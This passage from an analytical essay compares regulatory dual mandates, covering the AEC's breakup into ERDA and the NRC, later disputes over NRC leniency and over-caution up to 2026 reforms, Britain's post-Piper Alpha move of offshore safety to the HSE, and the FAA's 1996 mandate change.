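The AEC's fear of delay also led to a lawsuit against it. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their activities. The AEC had already angered environmentalists by declining to regulate the warm water that reactors discharged into rivers and lakes, arguing that its legal powers covered only radiation. It also read the new law narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, to let licensing boards consider environmental issues only if a party raised them, and to put off any such review in licensing cases until March 1971. The AEC's conflicting roles and its shortage of staff again both contributed, as officials worried about holding up new plants and the regulatory staff already had more applications than it could handle.

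Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery of the Act". The agency had to rewrite its rules, and licensing nearly stopped while it did so.

James Schlesinger, whom Nixon had moved from the budget office that summer to replace Seaborg, decided with his fellow commissioners not to appeal. He also replaced Price. In October he told an industry meeting in Florida not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's "political, social, and commercial battles". He argued that the AEC had been right to protect a young industry, but that the industry was now nearly mature and the agency should act as a referee.

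Schlesinger made these changes under the 1954 Act, while the AEC was still responsible for both promotion and safety. New leaders could evidently shift the balance between the two without a new law, but their successors could shift it back, and Schlesinger left in early 1973. In 1972 the AEC's plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine ended in embarrassment when the objections of the state geologist and other scientists proved well founded. Opponents increasingly attacked the agency's dual mandate, which one of them compared to letting a fox guard a henhouse.

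### The law of 1974

Nixon's first plan would have kept the AEC's dual mandate. In March 1971 he asked Congress for a Department of Natural Resources, which would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research but otherwise left the agency as it was. In June 1973 he proposed breaking up the AEC instead. Its laboratories would form the core of an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), and a new commission would take over licensing. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the Senate's version of the bill, attributes the change to the growing importance of energy research and the wish to make good use of the AEC's facilities.

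The proposals for both new agencies were at first part of a larger, more controversial reorganisation. On 7 November 1973, during the oil embargo, Nixon asked Congress to consider them separately so that they could pass sooner. He wanted the country to become self-sufficient in energy and, according to Walker and Wellock, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. Nuclear critics wanted a regulator with no stake in the industry's growth. The split could appeal both to people who thought the AEC licensed reactors too easily and to those who thought it took too long.

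Chet Holifield sponsored the bill in the House, although as a leader of the Joint Committee he had spent years pressing the AEC to build reactors faster. He had also called the breeder reactor "indispensable". Walker reports that Nixon endorsed the breeder in 1971 partly to win Holifield's support for reorganising the government.

Congress seems to have had several reasons for breaking up the AEC, and making nuclear power safer was probably not the main one, although it is often presented that way. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) gave the first detailed account of how the law passed. In the Department of Energy's announcement of the book (2025), Boyle, the department's chief historian, attributed the AEC's abolition to "various factors", and documents from 1974 support this. The Senate committee put consolidating energy research first and improving nuclear regulation second. It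 described separating regulation from promotion as an "additional purpose", a response to growing criticism. In the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file that officials prepared for President Ford's signature, the budget office's memo also begins with energy research. It then turns to separation, described as "a reform long sought by many groups". The Federal Energy Administration recommended signing because it favoured central management of energy research, and did not mention safety as a reason.

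The order of a list is weak evidence of what legislators cared about, and the senators did take the regulator seriously. They changed its proposed name from the Nuclear Energy Commission to the Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission, and wanted its membership to be politically balanced and technically qualified. Congress could also have moved the whole AEC, including licensing, into the new research agency, but that would have been hard to defend after the controversies over emergency cooling and Calvert Cliffs. Still, those controversies had been in the news since 1971 without producing a law, and the energy crisis made passing one urgent.

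President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened on 19 January 1975. ERDA, under a single administrator, took over the AEC's weapons work, laboratories and reactor development, along with energy research from other parts of the government. Its duties included encouraging the commercial use of every kind of energy, and the Senate committee wanted safeguards against giving any one technology unwarranted priority. Nuclear power therefore gained a separate regulator but no longer had an agency devoted to promoting it. In 1977 ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy.

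The NRC had its own office for safety research, one of three offices in the agency, so regulators no longer depended on a reactor development division to choose which experiments to pay for. The national laboratories, however, went to ERDA. For fiscal 1975, the budget office expected ERDA to have about $4.2 billion and 7,124 employees, and the NRC about $140 million and 1,900 employees. Building weapons and reactors costs more than inspecting them, and the NRC's expected staff was more than three times the size of the AEC's regulatory staff in 1971, though some of that growth came before the split. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, four of the first five commissioners had experience at the AEC.

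## Did the separate nuclear regulator become independent, or too cautious?

When the NRC opened in January 1975, most of its staff came from the AEC, and they went on licensing reactors and writing rules as before. According to Walker and Wellock, the important change was in the commissioners, who made the final decisions. Unlike the AEC's commissioners, the NRC's had no reactor programme to protect, so they had less reason to overrule their staff on safety.

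The new agency sometimes used this freedom. In October 1975 it published the Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC had commissioned to estimate the chance of a severe accident. The study put the risks of nuclear power far below those of fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics said the study overlooked many ways an accident could start and that its data did not support its summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

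### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The control panel did not clearly show the operators what was happening. The emergency cooling system came on as designed, but the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held and very little radioactivity escaped, though some 144,000 people left the area over five days. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

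President Carter asked a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It also found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it neglected the safety of plants already running.

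In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but they found the leak in time. Neither the NRC nor the manufacturer, which had supplied both reactors, made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it.

Promotional attitudes may be only part of the explanation. Walker and Wellock note that regulators and industry had both assumed that a break in a large pipe was the most likely cause of a serious leak. The AEC's long hearings on emergency cooling had also focused on that danger. A regulator with no sympathy for the industry could have made the same mistake.

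After the accident, the NRC tightened the training and licensing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site and set up an office to review operating data from all plants. It began to study how small failures could grow into large ones. It also stopped issuing operating licences and granted no full-power licence until August 1980, 17 months after the accident. Much the same staff had already worked in a separate agency for four years before the accident, so the accident probably changed their habits more than the split had.

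The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will, which would have given the agency less protection from the president. To balance this, it proposed a new oversight committee and a stronger role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that dated from the AEC. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

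Complaints of leniency continued long after these reforms. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, accused the NRC of giving in to the industry for nearly twenty years. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had still not made, and another 389 that operators said they had made but the NRC had not verified.

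In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the lid of the reactor vessel. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, which suggests that a regulator without that duty can still be reluctant to impose large, visible costs on a company.

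### The charge of over-caution

The opposite complaint is that the NRC has been too strict. Its staff have little reason to avoid delay, because the public will blame them for a meltdown but won't thank them for cheap electricity. The separate safety head in the worked example is in the same position.

In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025), President Trump argued that the NRC is too cautious. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. The NRC has authorised far fewer since then, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. The order also criticises the NRC for charging applicants by the hour, which it says rewards slow reviews, and argues that excessive caution can itself make people less safe because other sources of energy cause pollution.

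The year 1978 is an odd starting point for judging the NRC, because the agency was already three years old and utilities ordered no more new plants until the revival of the 2000s. The NRC could not authorise plants that no utility wanted to build. It did grant full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s. The order counts reactors by the date of their construction permits, so it leaves these out of the NRC's later record.

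After the 1973 oil embargo, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made unfinished plants very expensive. Regulation added to those costs, particularly when the NRC demanded changes to plants already under construction, so cost and regulation are not entirely separate explanations. But utilities stopped ordering new plants before the Three Mile Island accident and the rules that followed it.

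The two new reactors in the order's count, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, offer a rough test of whether the NRC was too cautious. Their owner applied for a licence in March 2008 and the NRC issued it in February 2012, after a review of nearly four years. The reactors entered commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, according to the NRC, so the review took about a quarter of the total time. Construction took most of the rest and went far over budget. In South Carolina, the owners of two reactors of the same design received their licence in March 2012 and abandoned the project in 2017, after spending about $9 billion. A faster review would not have saved that project, though four years is still a long time to wait for permission.

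Congress sets the NRC's budget, and longer reviews do not increase it, so the complaint about fees is weaker than it looks. But the NRC bills applicants by the hour, so they pay more when a review takes longer, and the agency has little reason to hurry.

The charges of leniency and over-caution can both be true, since they mostly concern different tasks: overseeing running plants and approving new designs. If the regulator closes a running plant, the owner loses money immediately and will protest loudly. The loss from delaying an unfamiliar design is harder to see, and part of it falls on customers who will never know they might have had the electricity.

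### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

Congress responded to criticism that the NRC was too cautious by passing the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act required the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In 2025 the NRC adopted a new statement, under which it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

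Executive Order 14300 went much further, requiring the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing ones running within a year. The NRC could pause a deadline only if the applicant was at fault, and caps on hourly fees would enforce the deadlines. The NRC also had to cut its total staff, though it could expand its licensing teams, and it had to finish revising its regulations by November 2026.

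The order also criticized the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of harm in proportion to its size. The NRC uses the model to justify requiring operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limit. The order says the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads to protection against doses smaller than those found in nature. The NRC had defended the model in 2021, when it rejected petitions to abandon the model. In July 2026 it proposed replacing the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirements with fixed thresholds.

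Other changes came quickly. Patel's July 2026 article, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules. In October the NRC finalised new procedures for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. These hearings often took years. The new targets are about a year for most cases and six months for the simplest, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026). Hearings will start while staff are still reviewing the application. The standards a reactor must meet remain the same.

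Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to new designs and other important safety questions. The committee's chairman supported the change. The change makes sense if the committee had been spending its time on routine cases, but someone now has to decide in advance which cases are routine.

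Many people who want a faster NRC worry about the scale of the reforms. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, find that the reforms are making the agency more efficient, but warn that careless further changes could damage its independence and public confidence in it. Senators wrote to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, in September 2026 that they supported efficient regulation, but questioned whether the NRC had studied the combined effect on safety of 27 rulemakings and changes to 71 guidance documents (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

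### The Department of Energy's role

The order gives the Department of Energy (DOE), which inherited the AEC's reactor development work, more influence over licensing. The NRC must offer a fast route for designs that the DOE or the military has already tested, reviewing only the risks that commercial use adds. The NRC completed the resulting rule in October 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes it as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the order.

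The rule is more cautious than the order. A company may cite an earlier DOE or military authorisation as evidence that its reactor's safety features work, but it must still show the NRC how that authorisation satisfies NRC regulations and account for any differences in design, site or hazards. The DOE therefore does not approve commercial reactors under this rule.

The promotional body's safety judgments could still carry great weight with NRC reviewers who have 18 months to reach a decision. The NRC could then come to depend on a promoter for evidence, as the AEC's regulators did. But those regulators' main difficulty was a lack of test results, and data from a working reactor are usually better evidence than calculations.

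### The president's power over commissioners

The 1974 law let presidents remove NRC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 13 June 2025 Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any of these reasons. NOTUS reported that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Hanson did not challenge the dismissal. Martucci (2025) reported in *Trump's NRC firing raises alarms at pro-nuclear and watchdog groups alike* that advocates of nuclear power were among those who feared the firing would hinder reform.

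A year later the Supreme Court removed most of the doubt about whether a president could do this. On 29 June 2026 it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. Chief Justice Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The case concerned only the FTC's statute, but Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) said that the NRC exercises the same kind of executive power.

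The NRC and the DOE are still separate organisations, but the president can now dismiss the heads of both. In practice, the NRC is now more like a separate ministry than the independent commission that Congress created.

In *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Jud Mathews argues that accidents are now more likely unless companies, insurers, Congress and the NRC itself do more to prevent them. He points to an overworked agency, unfamiliar reactor designs and a president who wants licences faster. Courts can still overturn an unlawful licence, but usually only after the NRC has granted it. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast, and there is no accident record yet to test it against.

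Defenders of the ruling could cite the Kemeny Commission, which also wanted the president to be able to dismiss the head of the agency. But the commission wanted to combine that power with stronger outside checks, whereas the NRC has just narrowed the role of its main expert committee.

### A duty to promote, or only to be efficient?

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026), says the new mission statement keeps the NRC a "non-promotional safety regulator" while giving more weight to speed. That is a fair reading of the ADVANCE Act. A regulator can avoid unnecessary limits on nuclear power without taking a side on whether companies should build more reactors. A duty to consider the harm delay causes also corrects the incentive that makes a single-purpose agency too cautious.

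The executive order is harder to defend as a demand for efficiency alone. It turns Congress's instruction not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily into a mission of "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It criticises the NRC for failing to promote nuclear energy, which had not been its job since 1975. When the NRC revises its safety rules, it must also be guided by national policies that include expanding nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Maintaining the country's reputation for nuclear safety is another of those policies, but an agency that writes safety rules with a capacity target in mind has taken on a promotional function.

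Supporters can answer that the target is for the government as a whole, and that the NRC must still refuse any reactor that does not adequately protect the public. The order requires officials to follow existing law, and Congress has not restored the AEC's dual mandate. But commissioners now risk losing their jobs if they give the target too little weight, so the NRC has something close to a duty to promote nuclear power for as long as a president wants it to have one.

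## Why did Britain move offshore safety out of its energy department in 1991?

Britain moved offshore safety out of its Department of Energy because the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 exposed how badly the department inspected oil platforms. The department also licensed oil companies and wanted them to produce oil, a conflict of interest that critics had complained about for years. This conflict was probably not the deciding factor, since Lord Cullen, the judge who recommended the move, seems to have cared more about which body knew how to check a company's management of safety. The government gave the work to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated factories, coal mines and nuclear sites, rather than creating a new commission as the US Congress had in 1974.

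### The Burgoyne committee

In 1980 three public bodies shared responsibility for offshore safety: the Department of Energy, the Department of Trade, and the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the HSE. That year a committee under J. H. Burgoyne, a specialist in industrial safety, reported on the arrangement. Its members agreed that one agency should take the lead but disagreed about which one. The majority chose the Department of Energy's petroleum engineering division, where the offshore inspectors already worked. Two trade union officials, R. Lyons and J. Miller, dissented and favoured the HSE.

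Parliament debated the report that November, and the energy minister, Hamish Gray, defended the majority's choice mainly on grounds of expertise (Hansard, 1980). Platforms packed high-pressure equipment into a small space where people also slept. Gray argued that inspectors needed constant access to geologists and reservoir engineers. The government's only experts in those fields worked in the same division, and there were too few of them to share out.

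David Owen, speaking for the Labour opposition, replied that the inspectors could take their knowledge with them, as nuclear inspectors had when they moved to the HSE. He said that inspectors in the Department of Energy also had another role, "to get as much oil ashore as possible". His reply did not fully answer Gray, because inspectors who moved would keep their knowledge but would no longer work close to the department's geologists.

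Owen also pointed to Norway, which had put its labour ministry in charge of offshore safety at the end of 1978. Burgoyne's majority had the impression that Norwegian officials enforced their rules "more rigidly and less knowledgeably" than British officials did, often at some expense to operators. Owen took this as a sign that the real objection to the HSE was cost.

The government sided with the majority. According to Hansard (1981), the Department of Energy took over in February 1981, with four inspectors on loan from the HSE. The HSE kept a formal role, in an arrangement Owen called "a dog's breakfast". The department enforced general workplace safety law offshore on the HSE's behalf, under an agency agreement, and had to submit its proposals for new rules to the HSE's management board and then to the commission.

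On paper, a body with no interest in oil production saw every proposed safety rule, but it could only comment on what the department chose to propose. Burgoyne's committee had wanted new regulations that set safety goals and left companies to decide how to meet them. Cullen later found that the department had made almost no progress towards writing them.

### What the inspectors missed

On the evening of 6 July 1988, night-shift workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, tried to restart a pump that was out of service for maintenance. They did not know that someone had removed its safety valve. The plate covering the gap was not tight, and condensate (a light liquid fuel) leaked out and exploded. The blast cut the main power and disabled the control room. The fire pumps did not start because operators had switched them to manual, and neighbouring platforms kept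 sending oil and gas into the pipelines that fed the fire. Many of the crew waited in the accommodation block for instructions but received none. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Of the 226 people on the platform, 61 survived.

Before the Piper Alpha disaster, the department had been warned about one of its causes. A worker died on the platform in September 1987, and the department's investigation found that a poor handover between shifts had contributed. The department successfully prosecuted Occidental. An inspector went back in June 1988, less than two weeks before the disaster. Whyte (1999) describes the visit in *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*. The inspector had ten hours for the whole platform and did not check the lifeboat and fire drills or the system for drenching the platform with water. He reported that Occidental seemed to have learned its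 lesson about handovers, and suggested another routine inspection in a year.

Scale in that system's pipes was a long-standing fault, and would have blocked many of the nozzles even if the pumps had started. Cullen judged the department's inspections to be "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Vielvoye, 1990).

The department was short of inspectors. Britain had 217 offshore installations at the time of the disaster, and Labour's energy spokesman, Frank Dobson, put the number of full-time field inspectors at eight in one speech and six in another. Cullen found that the department lacked the staff to investigate every accident, and Dobson said it had investigated only 40 per cent of fatal and serious accidents. Ministers blamed the shortage on competition for people with the right skills, and had raised inspectors' pay by 23 per cent before Cullen reported.

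Cullen agreed that the shortage had done harm, but doubted that more inspections of the same kind would have been enough. The inspectors sampled equipment for faults and paid much less attention to how the company managed safety, which was where Piper Alpha's worst failures lay. Occidental had a system of written permits meant to stop one team from starting a machine while another was repairing it. Its managers heard of no problems with the permits and concluded that there were none. An inspector who checks valves can easily miss this kind of management failure, because the valves are in place on most days.

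### Conflict of interest or competence?

Cullen's report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations. One was to have a single offshore safety regulator, which the industry had requested. Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity* (1990) describes the submission of the UK Offshore Operators Association (UKOOA), whose members wanted to deal with one authority instead of the four types of body they then dealt with, including the private firms that certified platforms.

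As in 1980, the main choice was between the Department of Energy and the HSE. Keeping the inspectors in a strengthened Department of Energy would leave them near the government's oil experts, but the HSE had more experience of regulating how companies managed major hazards. Cullen chose the HSE "on balance", but wanted offshore safety to have its own division there, with specialist inspectors and a chief executive reporting directly to the HSE's head. This partly addressed Gray's point that platforms were unlike anything on land.

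Accounts of Cullen's reasons conflict. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen had not based his recommendation on independence and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety (Hansard, 1990). Whyte writes that Cullen thought the department could not regulate safety effectively while also encouraging extraction.

Wakeham ran the department being criticised, so he had an obvious motive to play down any conflict of interest. But he was speaking on the day he published the report, to opponents who could soon check his account against it. One of them, Dobson, attacked the department at length in March 1991. The passages he used from Cullen concern poor inspections, badly trained and badly led inspectors, too few staff and outdated rules (Hansard, 1991). A finding that the department had favoured production would have suited his speech better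 than any of these, so Wakeham's version of Cullen's reasoning seems more likely.

Cullen wanted a regulator that could judge a safety case, a document in which the operator argues, with evidence, that its installation is safe enough. The HSE already had experience with similar documents for plants on land. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough had killed 28 workers in 1974. In 1984, after that and other accidents in Europe, Britain began requiring safety reports from the operators of the most dangerous onshore plants. Those rules did not apply offshore, and Cullen found that the Department of Energy's policy had cut offshore regulation off from modern practice elsewhere. When asked what had changed since 1980, Wakeham said that the industry had become more complex and the HSE much better able to regulate it.

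The disaster also weakened the 1980 argument for keeping inspectors in the same department as geologists. An inspector could see that Piper Alpha's permit system was failing without understanding the reservoir below it. Geology matters much more in preventing a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well, so the same reasoning would not hold for every kind of accident.

Conflict of interest may still help to explain the incompetence, because a ministry can neglect safety without deciding to put production first, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Dobson offered some evidence of such neglect. In 1983, 1984 and 1985, members of Parliament had asked energy secretaries to list their department's main achievements. The replies, 2,405 words by Dobson's count, covered privatisation and oil exploration at length but never used the word "safety".

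That is a debating point from a political opponent, and politicians usually boast about whatever voters notice. The department's troubles also had causes unrelated to its dual mandate. Oil companies could outbid it for engineers, and the government had called for lighter regulation of business in general in a 1985 white paper. A separate safety agency would have faced both problems, but it would probably have found it harder to go eight years without writing the rules that were its main job.

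### The transfer

On 10 December 1990 the energy department's safety directorate became the Offshore Safety Division under Tony Barrell, who came from the HSE. The division's staff moved into the HSE on 1 April 1991, along with some from the Department of Transport. The employment secretary took over ministerial responsibility for offshore safety the same day, as Wakeham had announced in a written answer in Hansard (1991), so offshore safety and oil development now belonged to separate ministries.

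The legal change took another year. At first the HSE enforced the offshore laws under an agency agreement with the Employment Department, according to Barrell's *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. In March 1992 the Offshore Safety Act gave the HSE power to enforce them in its own right. It also brought the existing offshore laws under the general workplace safety act of 1974, so that ministers could replace them with the goal-setting rules that Burgoyne and Cullen had recommended.

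Many of the inspectors were the same people, but the division grew quickly. Barrell started with about 100 staff. A year later the division had 226, including 108 inspectors, and it aimed to have about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise the division's budget from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95.

Ministers made the safety case regulations in November 1992, and they took effect on 31 May 1993, with some transitional arrangements, according to the HSE's evaluation of them. In its safety case, each operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks to people as far as was "reasonably practicable". In British law, this means an operator can leave out a precaution only if it proves that the cost, time and trouble would be out of all proportion to the risk. The safety case also had to show that the company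 had an adequate system for managing safety and a way to audit it. Cullen had proposed that a new installation should not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

This went further than the rules on land, where operators only had to give the HSE certain information. Barrell argued that the stricter rule was justified because people on a platform are isolated and an accident there can spread very quickly.

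Britain introduced the new ministry, staff, money and rules within just over two years, so later accident and leak figures cannot isolate the effect of changing the ministry. Companies were also spending on safety before the HSE took over. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reports UKOOA's estimate that operators would have spent £750 million on safety between the disaster and the end of 1990.

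Some of that money went on measures the Department of Energy had demanded. After Piper Alpha, it ordered operators to fit or move emergency valves that could shut off the pipelines to a burning platform. By December 1990 they had fitted more than 134, and the department had rejected requests for extra time on four others, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). A department that promoted oil could evidently impose expensive safety rules on the industry, but it did so just after 167 people had died, so this is weak evidence of how it would have acted without a recent disaster.

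### Pressure from outside

The ministry that promoted oil could still press for lighter rules after it lost control of the inspectors. By 1993 the Department of Trade and Industry had taken over energy policy and was working with oil companies on a campaign to cut the cost of new North Sea projects by 30 per cent. Whyte describes a report that year in which a group of officials, companies and trade unionists urged UKOOA to tell the HSE which safety rules the industry most wanted repealed or changed. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered*, cites a confidential note of a meeting at which the energy minister, Tim Eggar, urged operators to leave "no stone unturned" in looking for rules to remove.

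Whyte interviewed offshore workers, managers and inspectors, and concluded that the HSE had failed to stop a gradual weakening of the regime. He writes as a Marxist critic of the oil companies, and some of his evidence has an innocent explanation. Cullen too had wanted to replace many of the old detailed rules, so repealing one did not necessarily make platforms less safe. But the ministry clearly still had influence after the transfer, although it now had to persuade another body instead of giving orders to its own staff.

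### The European rule and the growth duty

In 2013 the European Union made separation a legal requirement through its offshore safety directive, *Directive 2013/30/EU*. Article 8 requires governments to prevent conflicts of interest between safety regulation and the functions of developing offshore resources, licensing companies and collecting revenue. Article 9 requires the safety regulator to act independently of policies unrelated to its duties under the directive.

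The directive covers environmental damage as well as safety, so the energy department became involved again. In Britain the HSE regulated offshore safety and the energy department regulated offshore pollution, so in 2015 the two formed a joint regulator, now called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. It continued after Britain left the EU. The department's share of the work belongs to its environmental regulator, while a separate body, the North Sea Transition Authority, licenses oil companies, so the arrangement is not a return to that of the 1980s. Still, the minister responsible for the environmental regulator is also responsible for oil and gas policy, so the separation is less complete than it was in 1991.

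Parliament has also given the HSE a small economic duty. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires certain regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth", and *The Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) Order 2017* includes the HSE. The duty does not apply when a regulator makes regulations, but the UK Government designed it to apply to operational decisions because it thought an earlier code of practice had changed regulators' behaviour very little.

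The growth duty falls well short of a dual mandate. A regulator that must "have regard" to growth has to consider it but need not give it priority, and nobody has asked the HSE to increase North Sea oil production. The duty is closer to the American ADVANCE Act's instruction not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. It may change little offshore, where operators can already cite the cost of a precaution under the test of what is reasonably practicable. But that test weighs the cost of a particular precaution against a particular risk. The growth duty brings in the wider economy, which gives an operator facing an expensive shutdown another argument to put to the inspector.

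## What changed when Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996?

In 1996 Congress changed a few phrases in the statute of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the members who settled the final text wrote that the agency could continue to operate as before. Because the change moved no staff, budget or office, it comes closest of the six cases to showing the effect of a new mandate alone.

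The dual mandate dated from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which the FAA's history attributes to a series of midair collisions and the approach of the jet age. Congress listed what the head of the new agency should consider to be in the public interest, without ranking safety above growth. The first item was regulating air commerce "to best promote its development and safety", and the second was the "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics".

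### ValuJet 592

On 11 May 1996 a plane belonging to ValuJet, a low-fare airline less than three years old, crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had sent old oxygen generators as cargo, and they started a fire.

The FAA had doubts about ValuJet before the crash. In February it had begun a 120-day special review because of the airline's rapid growth and four recent safety incidents, according to FlightGlobal. That month its staff in Washington drafted a memo recommending that the agency consider making ValuJet qualify for its certificate again. James Oberstar, a senior Democrat, told a House hearing, *Aviation Safety* (1996), that the memo never reached the FAA's administrator, David Hinson, or its head of regulation, Anthony Broderick. Three days after the crash, Hinson assured a Senate committee, "When we say an airline is safe to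 fly, it is safe to fly." The FAA grounded ValuJet on 17 June, citing 34 incidents, at least 13 of which had happened before the crash.

The next day the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to make safety the FAA's single primary mission. But Peña's department had been promoting new airlines too. In April, less than three weeks before the crash, he had celebrated its certification of 39 new jet airlines since early 1993 and mentioned an office that helped applicants through the process. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up* also reported that the FAA had 2,500 inspectors to oversee all airlines and had announced no plans to hire more. Changing the FAA's mandate would not add inspectors or reduce the secretary's enthusiasm for new airlines.

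### The text before and after

Congress made the change in section 401, "Elimination of dual mandate", of the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which became law on 9 October.

| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety | No such item in the FAA's list | "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| How to regulate air commerce | In a way that "best promotes its development and safety" | In a way that "best promotes safety" |
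| Civil aeronautics as a public interest | "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" | "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology" |
| The administrator's general duty | To encourage the development of "civil aeronautics and air commerce" | To encourage the development of "civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" |

Congress removed the FAA's duty to develop air commerce, which is roughly the business of carrying people and goods by air. The FAA kept its duty to develop civil aeronautics, a broader term that also covers aircraft design, and Congress added new technology to that duty. On a close reading, the FAA therefore lost more of its legal reason to favour airlines than of its reason to favour aircraft makers.

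The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* still requires the transportation secretary, who oversees the FAA, to consider "promoting, encouraging, and developing" a viable private airline industry when regulating the economics of air travel.

Congress has since given both officials more promotional work. In 2003 it removed the secretary's authority to build a supersonic airliner from the section on encouraging aviation and told the FAA to encourage construction at congested airports. In 2018 it told the secretary to "vigorously defend" approvals of American aerospace products abroad. Since 2024 the U.S. Code has also required the FAA to have a strategy for helping American companies export new aerospace technology. Helping manufacturers export is promotion even if Congress uses another verb, though some of this work also serves safety, because flying becomes safer when foreign regulators adopt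 good American standards.

### What Congress meant to do

The senators behind the change said it would make a real difference. Ron Wyden, who sponsored the Senate's amendment, gave the example of an FAA official who thinks better flight data recorders would greatly improve safety but be very expensive. Under the dual mandate, Wyden said, the official had to weigh the benefit against the cost to the aviation community, which Wyden found unacceptable (Congressional Record, 1996). Olympia Snowe told the Senate the next day that safety would now be the agency's sole mission (Congressional Record, 1996).

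The House and Senate conferees who settled the final text wrote in their report on the *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996) that they did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" that promoting air commerce could conflict with regulating safety. Bud Shuster, who submitted the report for the House, had called the promotion issue "a red herring" at the June hearing, arguing that the law had put safety first for 40 years. The 1958 list does not support him, since it put development and safety side by side.

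The House bill would have gone further than the final law by removing promotional language from the administrator's general duty as well as from the list of public interests. The Senate bill kept the duty to encourage civil aeronautics and added safety to it. The conferees chose the Senate's wording for the general duty.

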